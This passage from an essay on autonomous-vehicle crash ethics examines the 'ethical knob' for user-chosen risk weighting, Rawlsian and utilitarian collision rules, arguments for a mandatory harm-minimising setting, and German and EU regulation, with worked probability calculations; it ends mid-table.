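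The knob lets a car's owner change the setting later, unlike a market in which some cars come with altruistic software and others with egoistic software. Someone might accept more risk when alone and less with a child on board. Contissa and colleagues also suggest that egoistic mode could cover the passenger's family or other loved ones outside the car, as well as the people in it.

Passengers who share a car complicate the case for user choice. Read literally, altruistic mode would sacrifice a family of four to save one pedestrian, so a parent who chose that setting would also be choosing it for the children. Self-sacrifice is the easiest setting to defend on grounds of autonomy, but that defence applies only to the person who chose it.

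### A dial with weights

Three positions are enough only if the car knows for certain who will die. Real cars have to work with probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, *x*, is a number from 0 to 1. The passenger's life has weight *x*, and a third party's life has weight 1 − *x*. At *x* = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a third party's (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes correspond to 0, 0.5 and 1.

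For each possible action, the car multiplies the probability that the endangered person will die by the weight the user has assigned to that person. The result is the action's *expected disutility*, a measure of how bad it is likely to be. The car takes the action with the lower figure. To keep the calculation simple, the model counts only deaths and assumes that each action endangers either the passenger or the third party, but not both.

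In the paper's example, the user sets the knob to 0.6. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing a third party.

- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves, even though its user values the passenger's life more. If the danger to the third party falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the second figure becomes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight. An impartial car would still swerve, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The user's preference for the passenger therefore changes the outcome in the second case but not in the first.

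The setting at which the car changes its mind follows from the same rule. Let *p* be the passenger's risk of dying if the car swerves, and *q* the third party's risk if it goes straight. The car is indifferent when the two products are equal:

*xp* = (1 − *x*)*q*

Multiplying out gives *xp* + *xq* = *q*, so the tipping point is

*x\** = *q* / (*p* + *q*)

The car swerves if the setting is below *x\** and goes straight if it is above. In the first situation, *x\** is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, so a car set to 0.6 swerves. In the second, *x\** is 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58, so the same car goes straight. When the two risks are equal, *x\** is exactly 0.5, and even a slight preference for the passenger makes the car go straight.

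Adding people shifts the tipping point. Contissa and colleagues multiply each figure by the number of people in danger. With four passengers and two third parties, the figure for swerving rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and the figure for going straight rises from 0.36 to 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car that swerved before now goes straight. An impartial car would do the same, because swerving would cause two expected deaths (4 × 0.5) and going straight 1.8 (2 × 0.9). The tipping point has dropped to 1.8 / 3.8, or about 0.47.

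### How selfish a setting may be

Settings near the dial's egoistic end produce results that few people would defend. Contissa and colleagues give the example of a user who has set the dial to 0.95. Going straight will certainly kill a pedestrian, and swerving carries a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger. The car multiplies the probability of each death by the weight the dial gives that person's life, which yields 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for going straight and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for swerving. Going straight has the lower score, so the car kills the pedestrian. At 0.99, it would do the same to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk of death.

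They doubt that such behaviour would be lawful and say each legal system would have to set a threshold for acceptable selfishness, through regulation or court decisions, but they don't propose a number. Rearranging the formula shows what a given cap would permit. If going straight means certain death for one third party, the car will go straight whenever its single passenger's risk from swerving exceeds (1 − *x*) / *x*.

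| Knob setting | Weight of the passenger's life relative to a stranger's | Passenger risk above which the car accepts a certain death outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 per cent (never) |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67 per cent |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33 per cent |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 per cent |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5 per cent |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 per cent |

A cap of 0.6 would let users modestly favor their own lives. A cap of 0.9 would let a car kill a stranger to avoid a one-in-eight risk to the user, though it sounds only somewhat looser. A legislature would probably do better to debate the right-hand column than the position of the knob.

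A high setting may not protect the user when many people outside the car are at risk. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, imagines a driverless car with one occupant rounding a bend on a cliff road and finding a bus in its lane. If the car keeps going, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the bus driver will lose control while swerving back and all 31 people on the bus will die. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10 per cent chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Keeping going therefore means 27.9 expected deaths on the bus, and hitting the wall means 0.1 in the car, which puts the tipping point on the continuous dial at about 0.996. Even a car set to 0.99 would hit the wall. The egoistic mode of the three-position knob, which protects the passenger whatever the harm to others,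 would keep the car going.

The altruistic end of the knob has a matching problem, which Contissa and colleagues do not discuss. At *x* = 0.05, a car would accept its passenger's certain death rather than expose a pedestrian to a 10 per cent risk. Their threshold applies only to selfishness. An adult travelling alone could argue that such a sacrifice is nobody else's business, but I suspect that few users who chose that setting because it sounded kind would have understood the sacrifice.

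### Adding up harms or protecting the worst off

The knob sets whose life counts for more, but not how to combine the risks to several people. Contissa and colleagues add them up, as a utilitarian would. The philosopher Derek Leben had proposed an alternative in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would accept from behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing what position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would use the *maximin* rule, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leben's algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then applies maximin to those estimates.

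Contissa and colleagues compare the two approaches in a case that does not involve the passenger. Going straight carries a 0.9 risk of killing one pedestrian, while swerving carries a 0.6 risk of killing each of three passers-by.

| | Going straight | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum of the risks | 0.9 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | Go straight |
| Rawlsian: highest risk to any one person | 0.9 | 0.6 | Swerve |

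The Rawlsian car doubles the expected number of deaths so that nobody faces a risk as high as 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive and use the veil of ignorance to argue against it. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 chance if it swerves (the paper prints this as 0.5). They argue that a rational person would therefore prefer the car to go straight. In their view, the mistake is to treat a risk of death as the harm itself, since a person who dies after facing a 0.6 risk is no better off than one who dies after facing a 0.9 risk.

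This is persuasive if people behind the veil may assume they are equally likely to be any of the four. Rawls's own argument for maximin depended on their having no such odds, so his followers could reject the calculation's first step. In traffic, though, the assumption seems reasonable, since most people are a crossing pedestrian on some days and a passer-by on others. *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) also argues for rejecting Leben's answer.

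Contissa and colleagues concede that the Rawlsian approach looks better when the harms are certain and differ in severity. Suppose one pedestrian will lose the use of both legs if the car goes straight (a harm of 0.6), and three passers-by will each lose the use of one leg if it swerves (0.3 each). Going straight causes less total harm (0.6 against 0.9), but someone might prefer to swerve on grounds of equality. They call that conclusion very debatable.

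Adding up harms is also questionable when many small harms are weighed against a large one. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes a driver who can either risk permanent damage to a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will crush a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should set off the slide, because a claim to an undamaged car is too weak to compete with a claim to an undamaged arm, however many car owners there are. A dial that covered property as well as deaths would need some similar rule about which harms can be weighed against each other.

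The designer, not the user, chooses these rules, though a user might care more about whether their car adds up harms or protects the worst-off individual than about the difference between knob settings of 0.5 and 0.6. In case (a), the knob has no effect, so the outcome depends entirely on the rule for combining risks. Anyone who accepts Millar's objection to paternalism where a user's own life is in danger should want a second control, or an explanation of why one is enough.

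### Whether autonomy covers risks to other people

The comparison with informed consent is weaker in the tunnel case, because the passenger's consent cannot cover the risk to the child. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post suggested a better analogy, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Green (2023) makes a similar point in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, noting that nobody asks bystanders for consent before a self-driving car hits them.

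Steve has a better claim than Google to decide because his life is at risk and Google's is not. But Millar's argument doesn't establish that he has a better claim than the child, or than a public body that represents them both. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, think the decision belongs to "we the people".

The argument from autonomy thus supports settings below 0.5 much better than settings above it. If Steve is alone in the car and sets the knob below 0.5, he takes on a risk that would otherwise fall on strangers, and a rule forbidding it would be paternalistic in the sense Millar condemns. If he sets it above 0.5, he moves risk from himself to people who never agreed to it.

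Defenders of the egoistic half can reply that drivers already impose risk on pedestrians without asking for each one's consent. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) observes that philosophers widely treat driving as a clear example of permissibly imposing risk, and that most would reject a theory that forbade it. People are also allowed to care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives in many other situations, and the law is often lenient toward a driver who saves himself in an emergency. On this view, a knob that allowed some preference for the passenger would preserve a freedom that people already have.

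Kauppinen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He adapts an example by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose an activity he knew put others at some risk, and the pedestrian did not. If one of them has to be harmed, it is fairer that it be the driver. Kauppinen infers that designers should program self-driving vehicles by default to put the greater risk of harm on the user rather than on an innocent outsider. On the knob, that would mean a default below 0.5.

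His view has exceptions because responsibility comes in degrees. A careful driver bears little, so an innocent pedestrian might have to accept a small injury to spare the driver a much worse one. Someone rushing a heart-attack patient to hospital may bear none, because they could not reasonably have been expected to stay at home. A blind passenger with no other way of getting to work could perhaps make a similar claim.

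Outsiders can also lose their advantage by creating the danger. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck, which can avoid them only by heading for a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards the man, even though doing so would endanger one person instead of three, because the students created the danger. A knob with a single weight for all third parties would treat these students the same as the child who trips. Adding another weight for people at fault would help only if the car could judge fault in an instant, and Kauppinen thinks humans are currently better at this.

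Another objection is distributive. Berkey expects wealthier people to acquire autonomous vehicles first, while others keep driving ordinary cars. If the new vehicles systematically favour their occupants, road risks will shift from richer people to poorer ones. He argues that a principle of fairness rules out such programming whatever buyers prefer, at least where the conflict is with people in other vehicles. Robotaxis weaken the link between wealth and access to autonomous vehicles if fares are low enough, although Berkey anticipated that richer people might still buy their own cars.

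The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post gives moral uncertainty as a reason to let users choose, but that uncertainty also seems to favour particular settings. The post notes that many people would condemn a driver for killing the child, but few would condemn one for sacrificing herself. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should therefore sacrifice herself, and the post concludes that, other things being equal, cars should be programmed to sacrifice the driver. Another commenter on the post objected that a driver who gives up her life does something admirable, but few people would approve of forcing her to. That objection is a good argument for letting users choose a fully altruistic setting, but not for letting them choose an equally selfish one.

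### Whether a user can know what a setting means

Even if the law capped the knob at a level everyone could accept, users would still have to choose a position, and Millar's own standard requires that they understand the choice. Lin (2014) doubts this would be easy, since customers would need "soul-searching and philosophical studies" to find an ethical code they could live with.

The dial is also hard to interpret because similar turns can have very different effects. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the passenger's relative weight by 1.5, while the slightly smaller turn from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 11. Someone who feels "about 90 per cent" committed to protecting their family may not realise that they have valued each stranger at a ninth of a family member. Users also can't tell how often the setting will matter, because that depends on the mix of risks their car will meet. In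 the first two worked examples, the car would behave identically at 0.6 and 0.63.

The three-position knob is much easier to understand, but its outer positions are the extremes of the scale. Designers could instead describe each setting by its consequences, as the right-hand column of the table above does, or ask users about sample cases and work out the weight from their answers. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) explores a car that learns its own setting.

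Patients do not need complete understanding to consent to an operation either. They can consent without being able to reproduce its statistics, as long as the doctor explains the main options and risks. A defender of the knob can fairly ask for the same standard. But a knob setting is harder to explain than a single operation, because it covers every emergency the car might encounter, and nobody has thought of most of them.

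Users also depend on the car's software for the values of *p* and *q*, which they never see. Suppose the true risk to the passenger is 0.5, as in the first example, but cautious engineers have built the software to estimate 0.7. With the knob still at 0.6, swerving now scores 0.42 against 0.36 for going straight, so the car hits the pedestrian it would otherwise have avoided, even though the user has changed nothing. With accurate estimates, the user would have had to turn the knob past 0.64 to get that outcome, so the engineers' caution has in effect made the setting more selfish.

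The same dependence would affect a knob for ordinary driving. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* calls user choice an important requirement and proposes studies of which parameters each user prefers, but the car would still have to estimate the risks those parameters weigh. Millar wanted Steve's car to carry out Steve's decision rather than Google's. With a knob, the car would apply Steve's weights to Google's risk estimates, which Steve could not check.

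## The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against user choice on the grounds that a knob lets passengers decide how their own car treats other people, but not how other cars treat them. They accept the common view that most people would not want a car that might sacrifice them, but argue that a law requiring everyone to use such cars would still be in those people's own interest.

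### How free choice could unravel

People disagree about what a car should do in an unavoidable crash, and a liberal society often handles moral disagreement by letting each person follow their own view. Pan (2022) calls this the common solution in *Autonomous cars*, a slide presentation of Gogoll and Müller's article. Gogoll and Müller think it fails here because one person's setting changes another person's chance of dying.

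1. Some users choose a moral setting, which saves the greater number even at the user's expense. Others choose a selfish one, which protects the user however many people die.
2. The selfish users benefit twice. Their own cars never sacrifice them, and the moral users' cars sometimes sacrifice a moral user to save them.
3. The moral users realise that the others are taking advantage of them and, in Bracanović's account of the argument, eventually switch to selfish settings themselves.
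4. In the end "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", and more people die than if everyone had kept the moral setting.

Their example has two people in one car and one in the other. If both cars must minimise deaths, one person dies in a dilemma between them. If both are selfish, Pan gives the average as 1.5 deaths. That assumes each car is equally likely to be the one that has to choose, since the fuller car would kill one person and the emptier car two. Someone who doesn't yet know which seat they will have faces a one-in-three chance of dying if the cars minimise deaths and a one-in-two chance if they are selfish.

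Situations like this are called *prisoner's dilemmas*. Each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports experiments on choices of this kind, classifies the prisoner's dilemma as a social dilemma, a conflict between individual and collective interests.

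### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show the structure. Every dilemma sets one occupant against five outsiders, who may be pedestrians or people in other vehicles. Over time, each person is an occupant once for every five times they are an outsider. Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's article, therefore takes part in six dilemmas, once inside the car that has to choose and five times outside it. One unit of risk stands for being on the losing side once. (Nobody can die six times, so the units are best read as small, equal slices of risk.)

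- If all cars minimise deaths, Johanna's own car sacrifices her once and the other cars spare her five times. She bears 1 unit.
- If all cars are selfish, her own car protects her once and the other cars hit her five times. She bears 5.
- If only her car is selfish, her own car protects her and so do all the others. She bears 0.
- If only her car minimises deaths, it sacrifices her once and the other cars hit her five times. She bears 6.

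| Johanna's risk | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Her car is selfish | 0 | 5 |

Johanna lowers her risk by 1 unit in either column if she makes her car selfish. If she cares only about her own safety, she doesn't need to know what anyone else has chosen. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up bearing 5 units instead of 1. Each person who switches lowers their own risk by 1 unit and adds 5 units of risk to other people.

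Johanna does exactly one unit worse with the moral setting than with the selfish one in both columns. Other people's selfishness puts her in more danger but doesn't change that difference. A moral user who switches after learning that others are selfish must therefore be reacting to unfairness, since she would have gained just as much by switching before. Some users wouldn't react that way. Millar's Steve, who may believe he ought to risk his life for a child, has the same reason to do so whatever his neighbours have chosen. Users also can't easily see one another's settings, so the change described in the third step of the argument might take years or stop halfway.

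Even a partial shift to selfish settings would greatly increase the risk. If a quarter of the cars are selfish and nobody else ever switches, the average risk is 2 units, double what it would be if every car minimised deaths.

### From the table to a law

Gogoll and Müller describe their approach as *contractarian*, meaning that it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would have reason to agree to it. Johanna would have reason to agree to a mandatory setting even if she did not care about strangers, because she would bear 5 units if everyone chose freely and only 1 unit if every car minimised deaths.

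An agreement alone would not hold, because anyone who had signed it could still turn the dial and save the last unit too. Gogoll and Müller doubt that manufacturers could settle on a standard among themselves, since the companies are spread around the world and the standard would go against what customers want. They conclude that only the state can secure the better outcome, most easily through an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. Bracanović quotes the content of that standard: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

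Gogoll and Müller acknowledge that this line leaves open whether a person's age matters and whether "all people affected" covers pedestrians or only people in vehicles. The second question is a problem for a bargain among self-interested people, because someone who never rides in a car has nothing to offer those who do. The illustration avoids this problem by having everyone both walk and ride in cars.

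The rule would also make riding in a full car safer than riding alone. Gogoll and Müller welcome this incentive to share rides and think it highly unlikely that people would pay others to sit beside them for protection.

### How well the premises hold

Surveys give mixed support to the premise that users would choose selfishly. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects them. In a representative German survey by Krügel, however, participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. Gogoll and Müller say that the data they cite support their argument only weakly, because people can think an action is right without wanting a law that requires it.

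The argument depends on the premise that outsiders outnumber occupants. With one person on each side, as in the tunnel case, one person dies whether the car is selfish or self-sacrificing, so the argument gives no reason to forbid either. If the occupants are the larger group, a selfish car minimises deaths. An argument based on the number of deaths therefore applies only to cases like the third standard accident, in which several pedestrians face one passenger.

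Risk is a better measure, and it supports Gogoll and Müller's argument. A seat belt, airbags and a steel frame protect an occupant but not a pedestrian. If swerving carries a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger and going straight carries a 90 per cent risk of killing one pedestrian, a car that always protects its passenger causes nine times as many expected deaths as one that minimises them. The risks in conflicts between cars and pedestrians will often be unequal in this way, even when there is only one person on each side.

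The illustration also assumes that everyone has the same mix of roles. Suppose a long-distance commuter is the occupant in four dilemmas out of six. She bears 4 units under the mandatory rule but only 2 if all cars are selfish, so she has no self-interested reason to sign. Someone who never rides in such a car would bear 0 under the rule and 6 without it. The rule still saves the most lives overall, but to get the commuter to agree, its defenders would have to ask her to choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing how much she will drive. They would then be arguing from fairness and could no longer claim that the rule serves everyone's actual interests.

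The ratio of 5 to 1 is the same however often such dilemmas occur, but if they are rare, a law's drawbacks could outweigh its benefit. Contissa and colleagues warned that people might refuse to use impartial cars. If a mandatory setting kept many people driving themselves for a few more years, the resulting crashes could easily kill more people than selfish settings would.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, gives two further reasons for doubt. Current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so a car could not reliably follow an instruction to save the larger group. He also expects that most trolley-like situations would arise because somebody broke the traffic rules. Minimising harm could then mean sacrificing a law-abiding passenger for five people who ran into the road. He concludes that cars should brake rather than swerve by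 default.

Krügel rejects "hitting the brakes" as a way out, because cars distribute risk even in regular traffic, for example through the room they leave a cyclist. If this is right, the frequency premise is much easier to defend. Choosing a passing distance selfishly has the same structure as Johanna's table and doesn't depend on anyone meeting five pedestrians at a tunnel. The maxim would then need far more detail, since "minimise harm" doesn't determine a passing distance without a rule for how much delay to accept for a given reduction in the cyclist's risk.

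Even if all of this holds, it doesn't follow that the law must fix one setting, because a charge could also deter users like Johanna. Her switch lowers her own risk by 1 unit and raises other people's by 5. A tax or a higher insurance premium would stop her if she minded it more than 1 unit of risk. However, rich users could pay the charge and switch anyway, and Berkey already worries that the new vehicles will shift risk onto poorer people.

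A cap on selfishness avoids that problem. On Contissa and colleagues' dial, a car that must choose between certain death for one passenger and certain death for five outsiders protects the passenger only at settings above 5/6, or about 0.83. A legal limit of 0.75 would let users count their own lives three times as heavily as a stranger's, and every car in the illustration would still minimise deaths. The limit would fail in some other cases. With two outsiders the threshold is 2/3, so a car set to 0.75 would let both die. A lower cap would remove more of the loss but leave users less choice. Gogoll and Müller's strong case against unlimited choice is therefore much weaker against choice within a limit.

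### Paternalism and the offsetting of lives

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) discusses a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk killing them. In an automated car, the programmer or the learning system makes that choice. Even if the choice is correct, it comes from outside the person, and the Commission infers that people would be "no longer autonomous but heteronomous" (governed by someone else's law) in matters of life and death. It also sees a danger that the state would act very paternalistically by prescribing the correct action. Bracanović uses the same point to argue against mandatory settings.

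Gogoll and Müller partly invite this charge by defending the rule as in each user's own interest. But the rule restricts Johanna mainly to protect the five people outside, much as a speed limit restricts drivers to protect others. Hölzer cites John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and a ban on selfish settings easily meets that test.

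The prisoner's dilemma supports a limit on how selfish a setting can be, but not a ban on generous settings, because a lone passenger who chooses self-sacrifice is the only person harmed by that choice. A single setting for everyone would also take away Johanna's freedom to be generous.

The other objection is that a rule of minimising deaths treats people as quantities to be offset against one another. In German law, this objection rests on a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court ruling on a statute about hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments. On this view, five lives do not outweigh one, because lives should not be weighed against each other.

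### What the German Ethics Commission permitted and forbade

Germany's transport minister set up the Commission in 2016, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of that court, chaired it. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on twenty rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable harm.

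- Rule 7 puts human life first. A car must accept damage to property or animals if it can prevent injury to a person that way.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and forbids offsetting victims. It adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", and that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

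One sentence of Rule 9 seems to forbid counting lives, and the next seems to allow it. The report's explanation doesn't fully remove the tension. It first distinguishes cars from hijacked aircraft, because when engineers program a car, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of those it later kills. The Ethics Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

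This is very close to Gogoll and Müller's reasoning. In the illustration, everyone's risk falls from 5 units to 1, so the rule meets the condition of equal reduction. The condition is much harder to meet once people differ, as with the long-distance commuter, whose risk rises from 2 to 4.

However, the report then says that lives must not be offset against one another, even in an emergency, and that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. The next paragraph says the case may be different when several people are already in immediate danger, and that saving as many as possible would then seem reasonable. The members could not agree on this point and recommended further study. Kirchmair finds the passage confusing and notes that the members had no consistent explanation for their rule.

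The Commission treats self-protection similarly. It holds that a duty to give up their lives would violate users' dignity, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. This conflicts with Gogoll and Müller's maxim, under which the car sacrifices Johanna whenever that saves more people. But Rule 9 still forbids her to sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. If five such people are standing in the road and the car can avoid them only by going off the cliff, the report gives the programmer no clear instruction.

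### What the law requires

The 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. According to Kirchmair, the act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, it must take account of the importance of the interests at stake, ranking human life highest. If every option endangers human life, it must not give people different weights because of personal characteristics.

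The act leaves out the ban on offsetting and contains no duty to save the larger number. A decree in 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their owners' safety first. Under this rule, a car must not rank the protection of other people below that of its occupants. The European Union adopted nearly the same wording that August in its technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

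| | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German act and decree, 2021–2022 | EU technical rules, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a car favour people by age or other personal features? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants first? | Users have no duty to die for others, but must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No | No |
| Should it save five people rather than one? | No agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

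The second row matters most for the ethical knob. Settings above 0.5, which value the passenger's life more than a stranger's, appear to be unlawful in these cars, but the wording does not stop a car from putting outsiders first. German and EU law therefore come closer to limiting how selfish a setting can be than to requiring Gogoll and Müller's single setting. Neither gives the user any control within that limit, and Kirchmair observes that private actors decide what the act does not regulate. The act does require manufacturers to include software settings for how the car stores and transmits data, so a car's keeper has a legal right to privacy settings but not to behaviour settings.

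Kirchmair thinks the legislature should have settled whether vehicles must save the greater number. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states have a duty to protect life, and he argues that each policy needs a justification. A state that forbids counting lives lets the larger group die, while one that requires it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Leaving the choice to chance leads to more deaths over time. He concludes that the Convention probably neither requires nor forbids a rule to save the greater number, but that the duty to protect life may favour one. Like Gogoll and Müller, he asks what road users would accept before they knew which group they would be in.

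Kirchmair also weakens the comparison with the hijacked aircraft. Shooting down an airliner means certain death for the people on board, but swerving a car usually only changes several people's chances of injury. In his view, the software mostly compares probabilities of avoiding harm, which is easier to defend than choosing whom to kill. This argument applies to most crashes but not to the hardest ones, where death in the smaller group is almost certain. He accepts that the duty might favour the larger group even then.

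Kirchmair wants the law to contain numbers that software can use. The decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), gives one for braking by requiring a car to assume that moving vehicles can slow by at most ten metres per second squared. The act gives no figure for weighing one life against five. But the decree could help enforce a mandatory setting, because the federal vehicle authority can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, and nobody may use a modified car until the authority has approved the change. These rules would stop Johanna from secretly making her car selfish, at least if somebody checked its software.

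United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. According to Hölzer, it allows a car to swerve only on three conditions: swerving must be at least as safe for occupants and other road users as braking, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car that follows these conditions cannot swerve into one bystander to spare five people ahead, and it probably cannot drive its occupant into a wall to spare them either. The regulation also sets one rule for every car of this kind, but that rule can require the opposite of what Gogoll and Müller's maxim would.

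Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 have left Germany's rules on dilemmas in place. A July 2025 decree allowed remote driving. In early 2026, the government introduced a bill to simplify the terms the road traffic act uses for automated driving. A May 2026 law amended the 2022 decree, which still ties a car's weighing of risks to the three conditions in the 2021 act.

Few cars on German roads have had to apply any of this. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, reports that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached significant numbers in Germany by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand. EU-wide approval for Level 4 vehicles was still limited to small series of up to 1,500.

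## No life-and-death setting, or limited user choice

Gogoll and Müller disagree with the knob's defenders about who should choose a car's ethics setting, but both sides assume that the car should have one. Bracanović rejects that assumption and would leave life-and-death rules out of the car. Paul Formosa, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, keeps the setting but proposes a legally mandated default with limited user control.

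### Bracanović's case against both settings

Bracanović argues from two moral traditions, utilitarianism and *deontology*, the view that acts should be judged by principles such as Kant's rule against using people merely as means. He doesn't choose between them, because he thinks both give reasons against both kinds of setting.

He expects personal settings to be mostly selfish, citing a poll in which 64 per cent of respondents said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. A utilitarian would object to the partiality and the extra deaths. A Kantian would object to the lack of consent. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means of getting dinner, but the driver has agreed to this and is paid for it. Nobody can presume the driver would also agree to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting a truck.

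The Kantian objection fits some crashes better than others. Hölzer describes a hypothetical case where an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small occupied car into its path. That plan uses the small car's passenger as a barrier. The child in the tunnel case isn't used this way, since the passenger of the car that hits the child would be just as safe if the road were empty. To cover the tunnel case, Bracanović needs a broader reading of the Kantian principle, under which an act violates it if the victim would not have consented.

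A mandatory setting faces the same objection about consent, with the state in the user's place. Bracanović imagines a committee of human experts who can freeze time before each crash and deliberate for as long as they like. They would still treat the people affected merely as means if they didn't ask for their consent, so replacing the machine with human experts doesn't help. He doesn't think a referendum would help either, because a majority can be wrong.

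Like the German commission, he also objects that a mandatory setting takes the decision away from the passenger. But a car with no setting doesn't let the passenger decide either. It only avoids replacing the passenger's judgement with the state's, which is a much smaller gain for autonomy.

### Why a utilitarian might fear a life-saving rule

Bracanović disputes that a rule that minimises deaths is exactly what a utilitarian would want, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Five hospital patients are dying, each in need of a different organ, and a healthy person with the right tissue type has come in for routine tests. Killing that person would save five lives. Most utilitarians reject doing so, partly because people who heard of the practice would become afraid of hospitals, and more lives might be lost in the long run.

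John Harris's "survival lottery" makes the selection fair. Everyone gets a number, and whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients, a computer picks a donor at random for doctors to kill. No doctor chooses who dies, but people would still be terrified of being picked.

Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would frighten people in the same way, since it would sacrifice someone only because they happened to cross a particular street when a larger group was in danger. He adds that it would expose far more people, because almost everyone uses roads. He expects still more fear if a later version weighed people's health, profession and criminal record, using machine-learning software that nobody could explain to the public.

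The comparison has weaknesses. The hospital visitor was in danger only because of the doctors, whereas everyone near a road already risks being hit by a car, and the rule would reduce that risk for most of them. Bracanović anticipates the reply that safer roads would calm people, and answers that people would find a survival lottery terrifying even though it would also improve everyone's chances. He may be right, but a utilitarian would need evidence that the fear outweighs the lives saved, and Bracanović says he isn't trying to settle that empirical question.

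His point about frequency also works against him. The public has little reason to dread dilemmas if they are rare, and if they are common enough to dread, giving up a rule that minimises deaths would mean many more deaths.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović (2024) argues that a rule that only counts lives is unjust because it treats passengers and pedestrians as equal cases despite significant differences between them. He concludes that no moral solution is likely to win general acceptance and that reducing deaths through technology would be better.

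### What a car without the setting would do

Bracanović concedes that an impartial mandatory setting would save the most lives, followed by no setting and then personal settings. He supposes that cars without settings eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths and that settings would eliminate the other 20 per cent. He would still reject settings, because he thinks it matters how lives are saved. He points out that societies commonly refuse to torture kidnappers or pay ransoms, even when doing so could save someone.

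The example exaggerates the cost of his position, since no setting could prevent every death in unavoidable-harm cases.

His ranking is harder to assess, because he defines the car only by the rule it lacks and never says how it would move. A car approaching the tunnel has to do something, and the obvious policy is to brake hard and stay in its lane. The table compares that policy with the knob's egoistic setting, assuming that braking doesn't prevent the death. The first three rows are the standard accidents, and the fourth adds a danger to the passenger.

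| Situation | Who dies if the car brakes in its lane | Who dies under the egoistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Several pedestrians ahead, one passer-by to the side | The pedestrians | The passer-by |
| (b) One pedestrian ahead, a wall to the side | The pedestrian | The pedestrian |
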